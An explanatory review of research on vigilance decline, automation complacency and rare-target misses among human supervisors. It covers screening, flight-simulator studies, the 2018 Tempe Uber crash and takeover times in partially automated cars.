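The largest field study, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), followed 360 specialists in England as they read screening mammograms from more than a million women. The specialists worked at their own pace and took breaks when they chose. Between the start of a session and the 200th woman, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, and the average time they spent on each woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Most recalled women do not have cancer, so the drop in recalls was mainly a drop in false alarms. The share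 of cancers they found did not change significantly.

This is weaker evidence against a decline than it sounds. The model's best estimate is that cancers detected fell from 7.1 per thousand women at the start to 6.4 at the 200th case, and the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3 percent. These figures count 20 minutes without a decision as a break. If ten minutes counts as a break, the estimated detection rate rises slightly instead. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women did find that correct recalls fell by 5 percent over the first hundred cases, while false alarms fell by 19 percent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that specialists in both countries became stricter about recalling women and searched for less time, and that this led to more missed cancers in Norway because specialists there were already stricter or quicker.

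### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the vigilance decrement may be partly a by-product of how psychologists study it. People in an experiment know that nobody will die if they miss a target. The targets are usually brief and artificial, and the experimenter decides when they appear. Of 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted only four of people doing real work: two of radar operators, one of baggage screeners and one of breast screening. (The count is a little low, because it leaves out Meuter and Lacherez.)

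The decline appeared in real work before anyone reproduced it in a laboratory. A British report from 1944 found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes and fewer aircraft after 45, though it gives little detail and omits the number of operators. According to *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research from the American research organisation MITRE, the wartime decline was greatest when signals were brief, rare, faint and simple. Mackworth's clock reproduced these conditions fairly well. Screening bags and reading mammograms involve different conditions, so the clock experiments may be a good guide to wartime radar but a poor one to inspection.

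Evidence from later radar work is mixed. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau et al., 1995) found no decrement in operators watching for aircraft entering Canadian airspace, with simulated aircraft mixed into the live traffic, though it included only 16 people. But *Attention and Vigilance*, an OGHFA briefing note on human factors in aviation, reports that air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 minutes of rest than when they alternated an hour of each, especially at night.

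Differences in who sets the pace may explain some of the disagreement. Ghylin and colleagues review several studies of industrial inspection. Aircraft inspectors who used electric currents to find cracks worked at their own pace, took breaks when they wanted, and did no worse in the second half of a four-hour task. On a poultry processing line, where the conveyor keeps moving, inspectors improved at first but then declined for more than an hour and ended up worse than they had started. An expert who looked for weeds from a helicopter did almost 50 percent worse in the afternoon than in the morning.

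In one exception, trained inspectors who used fluorescent dye to find cracks detected fewer as time went on, but when the same researchers ran the task in a laboratory with experienced people, detection did not change significantly. If the laboratory alone caused the decrement, the results should have been reversed.

### What a screener has and a supervisor lacks

A screener can stop the belt, reverse it and look at a bag again. Speed and colleagues point out that, by contrast, no signal in See and colleagues' meta-analysis lasted longer than a second and a half. A two-second lapse therefore usually just delays a screener, but it may make someone watching Mackworth's clock miss the signal. The screener also sees a different bag each time, knows why the search matters, and gets regular targets and immediate feedback, which can slow the decline in laboratory tasks too.

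People who supervise automation have fewer of these advantages.

| | Baggage screener | Driver of a Level 2 car | Trader watching an algorithm | Programmer approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the pace | Mostly | No | No | Yes, while the agent waits |
| Can look again before harm occurs | Yes, while the bag is on the belt | Often not | Often not, because orders keep going out | Yes, before approving |
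| Has regular targets to find | Yes, inserted ones | No | Not usually | Not usually |
| Learns of missed faults | Yes, if inserted | Only after a near miss or a crash | Sometimes, from the losses | Sometimes much later |

The programmer's position is most like the screener's, and a company could make it more so by inserting harmful-looking test actions among the requests for approval. It could add similar tests to a trader's display. Planting steering faults in cars on public roads would be too dangerous, so drivers will probably not get such tests. The steady hit rates from baggage screening are therefore a poor guide to what a Level 2 driver can do. The falls at high load should worry anyone who expects a programmer to approve actions quickly for hours.

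There is much less field evidence on control-room staff and camera operators, and neither group appears in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' count. These workers' performance is also harder to score. *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, a report for the US Department of Transportation, notes that people in air traffic control, nuclear control rooms and security surveillance often have to interpret what they detect.

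### Threats rarer than the inserted ones

Real threats are much rarer than inserted ones. An opinion article in Passenger Terminal Today, a trade magazine, puts the chance that a screener will face a real threat or a covert test as low as one in 100,000. If this rough figure applies to each bag, inserted threats are about 2,000 times as common, and a screener with the same workload as those Buser and colleagues studied would meet a real threat or covert test at most about once every two years.

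Hit rates for inserted threats may therefore be much too optimistic. In an undercover operation that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, screeners missed over 70 percent of mock knives, guns and explosives, whereas Buser and colleagues' screeners missed about 15 percent of inserted threats. The comparison is unfair, because undercover testers may hide things more cleverly than a computer that picks bags at random. A simulation of camera surveillance avoids this problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that people missed about 45 percent of threats when only two occurred in two hours, but 25 percent when threats were more frequent. The participants were volunteers, however, and threats are rarer at a real checkpoint than even two in two hours.

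Field records also cannot show whether detection of such rare threats declines during a session. To distinguish a hit rate of 85 percent early in a session from 80 percent later, at conventional levels of statistical significance and power, researchers would need about 900 threats from each period. At one threat per 100,000 bags, those 1,800 threats would be spread across 180 million bags, and someone would have to search every bag by hand to find out what the screeners had missed.

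## Why people miss the rare failure of a reliable system

A screener who encounters a real weapon once in two years could miss it in the first minute of a shift, before the vigilance decrement has had much effect. Two other effects are more likely causes, and both arise because problems are rare. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less often because it has been reliable. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, because people give up too soon while searching or answer "nothing there" out of habit.

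People learn from experience that a system is reliable or that targets are rare. They remember this between shifts, so either expectation can make a supervisor more likely to miss a failure, even at the start of a shift. Breaks help on a long watch but probably do little to prevent this, because a rested supervisor still knows that the system hardly ever fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates most of the experiments. It deals mainly with process industries, where a plant may run automatically for weeks and an operator has to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones. Better automation makes those tasks rarer, so the operator gets less practice at them.

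When operators only monitor a system, their manual skill fades first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again, and will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

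Operators' knowledge also fades, and some of it must be current. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation would not have. At one plant, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present.

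Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the process is beyond control. This delay leaves the operator less time to respond.

Some of the obvious remedies don't work well. Plants used to make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators more to find, but they would then stop trusting it. Bainbridge preferred a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

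Bainbridge also overstates the evidence from Mackworth's experiments when she says that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". Most observers in those early laboratory watches still reported about half the signals or more after an hour, so people could do the task, but not reliably. Her better argument does not depend on attention. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the plant may have a computer because human judgement was not good enough.

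### Failures in a flight simulator

Bainbridge argued from examples and a few studies of operators. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, forty people each did four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

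Some people supervised an automated routine that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 or only 9. For others, the routine switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant routine caught about 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82 percent for people with the changing one. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the malfunctions the routine missed, however reliable it was.

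The experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of consistent performance than about high reliability, because the groups with an unchanging routine included people whose routine always performed poorly. Even the better routine missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an autopilot.

In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the comparison with 12 people and moved the gauges to the middle of the screen, in case people had missed failures only because the gauges were off to one side. People still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had made the failures more realistic by having the automation fail just once in a session. People who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure near the end of the session than near the beginning, which suggests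 that the effects of complacency and the vigilance decrement can add together.

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that someone was checking too little. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and an operator with several displays looks at that gauge every thirty seconds. The operator will miss two faults in three, even though thirty seconds may be a sensible interval for a gauge that rarely shows a fault. Before calling the operator complacent, one would have to work out how often a well-organised person would look. The objection does not explain why people did so much better with a changeable routine on the same gauges, but it matters after an accident, when investigators can see that someone missed a failure and are tempted to infer carelessness.

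Experience alone does not seem to prevent complacency. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. Practice with failures may help more. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had seen a diagnostic aid go wrong during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could. Varying the reliability of a real system, as was done in the simulator, would mean making it less reliable some of the time, which is hard to justify in a car or an aircraft.

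### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Complacency experiments measure how people divide their attention between an automated task and other tasks. In experiments on the prevalence effect, people have a single task, and researchers change only how often the pictures contain something to find. Each picture also stays on the screen until the person decides, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so a momentary lapse in attention should do little harm.

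People miss targets more often when they are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures that somewhat resembled X-rayed baggage. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues thought that people miss rare targets because they search for less and less time when they keep finding nothing. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people often saw the target, but only after they had pressed the key for "absent". They had 20 young adults look for tools among toys, birds, fruit and clothes. Half could reverse their last answer by pressing another key during the next picture.

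| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The last two columns describe the same ten people. In the 1,000 pictures where tools were rarest, each person had 20 to find, for a total of 200. They first missed about 54, then corrected about 34 of those mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. With only ten people, though, the remaining difference between 4 and 10 percent could be real and still fail a statistical test. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that in harder searches people often missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. An "undo" button is still a simple safeguard where a supervisor makes many quick decisions and the action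 can wait a few seconds, but it wouldn't help a driver, whose actions can't wait.

When targets are rare, people also need stronger evidence before they report one, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. They look directly at fewer objects in each picture, too.

Like students in laboratories, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect, according to studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Players of a baggage-search game found 92 percent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Several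 studies have found that people miss a larger share of road hazards when hazards are rare, and *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* extends the finding to even the most dangerous ones.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), however, found no prevalence effect even in novices, possibly because the task was easy and people made few mistakes however often targets appeared. Rarity may therefore not make people more likely to miss a failure that is obvious once they look at it. Designers can use this by making systems fail conspicuously, as Bainbridge also recommended.

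### Planting targets

Most attempts to improve searches for rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Forcing people to wait before answering did not remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. Recording them on video improved their searching in general but did not help with rare targets in particular. Asking people to pick the object most like the target eliminated the effect, but at an airport it would mean picking an object from every bag. The effect came back when researchers also asked whether the chosen object really was a target.

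Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. That remedy interrupted the search with a burst of pictures in which targets were common and gave people feedback on each one. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among L's in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra pictures scattered among these, each containing a T that was marked with a red circle after they answered. Others saw their 50 extra pictures in one burst, as in the earlier experiment. Both groups found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra pictures, and took longer to decide that there was no target (about 3.0 seconds against 2.8).

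False alarms did not rise, and Becker and colleagues took this to mean that sensitivity had improved. But the false alarm rate was only about 1 percent, which weakens this conclusion, as low rates do in many vigilance experiments. A later eye-tracking experiment in the series is more persuasive. Extra targets drew people's gaze towards objects that resembled the targets, without changing how many objects people examined or how much evidence they wanted. The benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common, and did not depend on the feedback alone.

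The most important result for supervisors came from a search for two targets, T and O. Extra pictures of one letter helped people find that letter but did much less for the other. So the guns that airports project into X-ray images probably help screeners find guns, but may be little help with a weapon of an unfamiliar shape. A company that plants harmful-looking actions among an AI agent's requests for approval would face the same limit with failures it has not thought to plant, which are the ones it most needs people to notice.

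### Eyes on the road

Level 2 driving combines a reliable system, rare hazards and a watch that may last hours. Watching the road is officially the driver's only task, and Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers did well when they had only one task. This result isn't reassuring, because drivers don't behave like volunteers in a laboratory and have to do more than notice a hazard.

In a 2018 study by Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, people sat at the wheel of a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for vehicles that posed a hazard. Although they had no other task, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on. This decline is a vigilance decrement, and it would add to any complacency.

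In the same year, Victor and colleagues put 76 people in real cars on a test track. For about half an hour, the automation drove almost faultlessly while the driver supervised it. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

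These drivers had noticed the hazard but apparently did not grasp that the car would not deal with it. The experiment therefore shows a gap in any rule that treats watching as a supervisor's whole duty, because a driver can comply fully and still not act. The experimenters designed the situation to provoke this mistake, so 28 percent is not an estimate of how often drivers make it on ordinary roads.

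Data from public roads suggest that drivers' attention also slips as they get used to the technology. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2020 that drivers of a Volvo with partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as when they first got the car. In 2024 the institute rated 14 partial automation systems on their safeguards for keeping drivers attentive, and 11 were rated poor.

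In the same year, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In 211 of the 467 crashes it sorted by type, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. A count of crashes leaves out the times when drivers did step in, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of failures drivers miss.

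### Asleep at the wheel

Some drivers have stopped supervising altogether. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, September 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, of Tesla owners sleeping or otherwise distracted while using Full Self-Driving, which requires driver supervision despite its name. One owner, who admitted to sleeping while the system drove, said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." The system has improved, and this owner became complacent as it did.

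China has had similar cases. In *太危险，男子高速打开“智驾”后睡着了！*, a report for Chinese state television, 李 and 曹 (2026) describe a man who slept at the wheel on a motorway on 1 October with driver assistance on. Another motorist drove alongside for about three minutes, sounding the horn without waking him. He woke in a traffic jam, perhaps because the car braked. In two other cases in 2026, drivers using assistance hit the central barrier, one after turning round to get a phone from the back seat and the other after bending down for a water bottle. Traffic police held each driver entirely responsible. China's Ministry of Public Security likewise treats drivers as responsible in general, saying that no car on sale in the country can drive itself.

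Videos and news stories cannot show how often drivers fall asleep at the wheel, because people film what is shocking and a driver who sleeps through an uneventful journey may go unnoticed. They do show drivers defeating the equipment meant to keep them awake. Tesla's cabin camera follows the driver's eyes and head, and the car also detects when the steering wheel moves. According to Popa, owners have fooled the camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, asked the government whether the camera still works when the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encouraged drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD", because it seemed to invite them to rely on the system when they were least fit to supervise it.

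A camera that is hard to fool would help greatly with drivers who sleep or use their phones, because a driver with closed eyes cannot notice anything. It would also catch drivers whom a steering-wheel sensor misses, such as someone who reads with a hand resting on the wheel. It would not have helped the 21 drivers on the test track, who were already looking at the object they hit.

A camera also needs time to confirm that the driver has looked away, and a fatal crash in Arizona shows how little time there may be.

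### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 40 miles an hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's only occupant was an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second.

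| Time | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds before impact | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 seconds before | First detects the pedestrian, and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 seconds before | Leaves a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking | Still looking down |
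| About 1 second before | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds before | Sounds an alert | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 seconds after | | Brakes |

The software failed because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path.

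Uber had also programmed the car to wait a full second before responding to any emergency that called for hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit after the delay, it would only slow down gradually. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off, partly because its radar would have interfered with Uber's. Uber had thus made the operator almost the only safeguard against an error of this kind.

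The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful. But Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road throughout, with her hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, so the time she had to react should be counted from when she could first have seen Herzberg.

The operator had a clear line of sight for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB accepted that drivers in a bend tend not to look beyond their own lane, and that even an attentive operator might have noticed Herzberg only when the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped the car in time. Overall, it estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

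These figures look conservative. At the braking force that police measured on that road, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet. The car could have held that speed for the first 173 of the 243 feet, about 2.7 seconds, and still have stopped before reaching Herzberg. She was also moving, so slowing down might have been enough to let her get across. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking on 20 versions of her path. The simulated car braked automatically 1.4 seconds before impact, and it missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the result still suggests that an operator who braked that late could have saved her.

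The operator looked up about four-tenths of a second too late for that, and she still had to understand what she saw and move her foot. A camera that warned her after five seconds of looking away would not have helped, because the warning would have come just as she looked up. A three-second limit would have warned her about three seconds before impact, which might have been enough. More usefully, it would have warned her repeatedly in the minutes before, because she had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes or so, seven of them for at least three seconds. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds.

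### Who was responsible

The car had a camera pointed at the operator, but it only recorded her and gave no warnings, and her supervisor did not report watching any of the recordings. Uber's managers rarely checked such videos unless someone had reported a violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the company's rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. They probably missed other violators because they checked so rarely.

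Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car, one watching the road and the other taking notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make note-taking easier, which let it run more cars. The change removed a colleague who could also spot hazards and who would have noticed the operator using a phone. It also gave the operator a second task, and in the flight-simulator experiments, people had become complacent when they had other tasks to do.

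NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That description fits someone who had completed the route 73 times in a self-driving car, but her behavior looks more like a decision not to watch than a gradual loss of attention. She had put her phone in the console before setting off, and records from a streaming service show that a television show was playing on it for the whole trip. Months of uneventful driving may have made that decision easier. NTSB had already blamed a mixture of inattention and overreliance for Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018.

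Her lawyers, however, said in court that while the television show was playing, she had been looking at a messaging app on her phone that Uber's staff used, Fox News reported. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records show no activity at the time. If her lawyers were right, the distraction came partly from her employer. That would affect how much she was to blame, but she would still have had no more time to react.

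Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, uses the case to ask whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly when such a car fails. It treats the car as Level 3, in which a driver may look away until the system asks for help. Uber's instructions were much closer to Level 2, in which the driver must keep watching the road, and Vasquez needed to respond instantly only because she had not followed them. The defence would have done better to ask whether anyone could keep following them, alone, night after night, in a car that almost always drove itself correctly.

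No jury had to answer the question, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. The plea left open whether the offence would count as a felony, and a court could reduce it to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

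## How long drivers take to resume control

Investigators of the Tempe crash estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Elaine Herzberg and respond. Whether a driver can act that quickly depends largely on what the driver is doing at the time. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, but a Level 3 driver may be reading a magazine. Researchers have timed thousands of people in both situations, nearly all in driving simulators.

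### From the request to the first action

Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. It is usually longer than simple reaction time, which is how long someone takes to respond to a signal they are waiting for. In one experiment, people who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). Drivers who are controlling the car themselves take about one second to respond when traffic brakes unexpectedly, according to *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017). But in an experiment by Young and Stanton, drivers took 2.1 seconds to brake when the car controlled its own speed, and 2.5 seconds when it also steered. These figures come from different researchers and conditions, but they suggest that automation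 adds a second or more to response time even when drivers are not using a phone.

Some researchers measure takeover time until the driver's hands reach the wheel, and others measure it until the first deliberate input (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*). An input usually counts as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent of its travel. Drivers get their hands to the wheel in about the same time whatever the traffic is doing, so a study that stops measuring there can miss the effect of a difficult situation.

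In most experiments, the time budget ends when the car would hit an obstacle or leave the area where its automation works, so the driver must act before then to prevent a crash.

Within the takeover time, the driver has to hear, see or feel the request, look up, put down anything they are holding, understand what is happening on the road, choose what to do, and do it. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, likewise begin with the driver looking back at the road and scanning the scene. The stages can overlap, because a driver can put down a phone while looking up. Experimenters can time the movements of the eyes, hands and feet, but they cannot see when the driver understands the scene.

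Drivers can also act before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake, and so would appear to have good takeover times, but could then do nothing else to prevent a collision.

### What 129 experiments found

The largest collection of takeover times is Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, which covers 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. The experiments produced 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of people in each set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers must have varied even more, because each mean combines the times of several drivers. The longest mean seems to come from an experiment in which the car counted down for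 a minute before giving up control, so those drivers had no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which is the best way to find out what causes a difference. The table gives the average change in takeover time, in seconds.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Holding a device | +1.33 |
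| Eyes closed instead of open and alert* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Looking at something hands-free | +0.29 |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| Takeover request instead of no warning | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 |

The comparisons marked with an asterisk each come from five or fewer experiments, so they are less certain.

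Holding a device delays drivers much more than just looking at one, partly because they have to move their hands back to the wheel. In a separate experiment, Zhang and others found that this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the request, especially when the hands had far to go. Watching a film on a fixed screen is therefore probably safer than watching it on a phone held in the hand, and Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices wherever urgent takeovers can occur.

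A statistical model combining all the results multiplies the effects together. For a driver in a Level 3 car who is looking at a fixed screen when an urgent request sounds, with no other traffic to consider, the model's mean takeover time is 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by about 1.26, having to allow for traffic by 1.2, and a non-urgent request by 1.6. If all three apply, the mean is about 5.2 seconds.

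The evidence on how traffic affects takeover time is inconsistent. Sekadakis and Yannis analysed 51 studies and found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation added only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. Heavy traffic may well keep drivers alert before the request but give them more to take in after it.

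Age has no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. This is surprising because simple reactions slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to.

The overall average may be misleading because drivers tend to respond faster at their second takeover. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had just practised. A driver whose first request comes after months of quiet motorway journeys may well be slower than the average participant, as Bainbridge's argument about lost practice would predict.

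Drivers took 1.19 seconds longer to resume control when their eyes were closed, but they had closed them because an experimenter asked them to and were not necessarily asleep. They were expecting the takeover request and only had to open their eyes. A sleeping driver has to wake first, and may be too groggy to drive well for some time afterwards. The figure is therefore best read as the delay from not seeing the road, and a sleeping driver might take longer. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their wider analysis because many experiments did not record it.

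### Ability and willingness

Drivers take longer to resume control when the situation is less urgent. In Zhang and colleagues' collection of studies, the average was 2.25 seconds when a crash was imminent, 3.03 seconds when the situation was moderately urgent, and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry. Drivers with more time could check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over, so a slower response does not necessarily mean a less capable driver.

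Average takeover time reflects both how quickly drivers can take over and how quickly they choose to. Drivers who take eight seconds when they have thirty may not need all eight. A car maker therefore cannot set the time budget by measuring takeover times under a generous budget and adding a small margin, because drivers take longer when they have more time.

Drivers given more time do not always take longer to resume control. A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, included in Liang and colleagues' review of 100 articles, tested time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Mean takeover time rose from 2.1 to 3.0 to 3.5 seconds across the first three budgets, then fell to 3.1 seconds with the longest.

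Takeover times come closer to showing how fast drivers can respond when the warning is very short. A tight deadline evidently makes people faster, but not always fast enough to meet it. In one experiment by Payre and colleagues, drivers given two seconds to take over needed 4.3 seconds on average. Those given thirty seconds took 8.7 seconds the first time and 6.8 when the long warning came after the two-second emergency.

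Even experiments with urgent takeovers can underestimate how long drivers take to respond. A driver who has not responded by the time the car hits the obstacle has no takeover time to include in the average. If nine drivers take two seconds and the tenth never reacts, the mean is still two seconds. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the published means too low, and that their analysis cannot show how much time is safe.

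### Takeovers without an emergency

Most takeover requests need not be emergencies. For example, the need for a driver to take over at a motorway exit is predictable long before the car reaches it. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, engineers at the University of Southampton, thought researchers had neglected these ordinary takeovers. They published their experiment as *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, and Eriksson's thesis describes it in detail.

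Eriksson turned a Jaguar into a simulator and tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in it. The car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon told the drivers either that they should resume control or that automation was available again, so each drive included about twelve takeovers. Eriksson told them to comply only when they felt it was safe. They had nothing else to do on one automated drive and read *National Geographic* on another.

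| | Median takeover time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No other task | 4.6 seconds | 2.0 to 25.8 seconds |
| Reading a magazine | 6.1 seconds | 3.2 to 21.0 seconds |

These medians are well above the 2.5 seconds that Eriksson found across earlier studies, most of which tested urgent takeovers. The longest time, 25.8 seconds, came from a drive without a magazine, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. Some drivers probably waited until they felt comfortable, as instructed. They may also have spent part of the time reaching for the button that switched the automation off, which was on a tablet in the centre console. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how long people choose to take, but much weaker evidence of how long they need.

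The time drivers take to resume control still matters for design, because hurrying them through a routine handover creates unnecessary danger. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson gives the example of a seven-second warning, which might lead drivers to swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Such reactions are acceptable when the alternative is a crash, but not at a planned motorway exit. Stanton added that designers should allow for the whole range of takeover times instead of the mean or median.

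Researchers have not settled how much warning is best. Gold and colleagues concluded in 2013 that drivers needed at least seven seconds, and many later experiments used that figure. Most warning times recommended since then are between 5 and 15 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. When they subtracted the takeover times from a selection of these warning times, about six seconds remained on average, more than twice the mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This remainder, which they call a takeover buffer, gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and allows for errors in predicting how long the driver will take.

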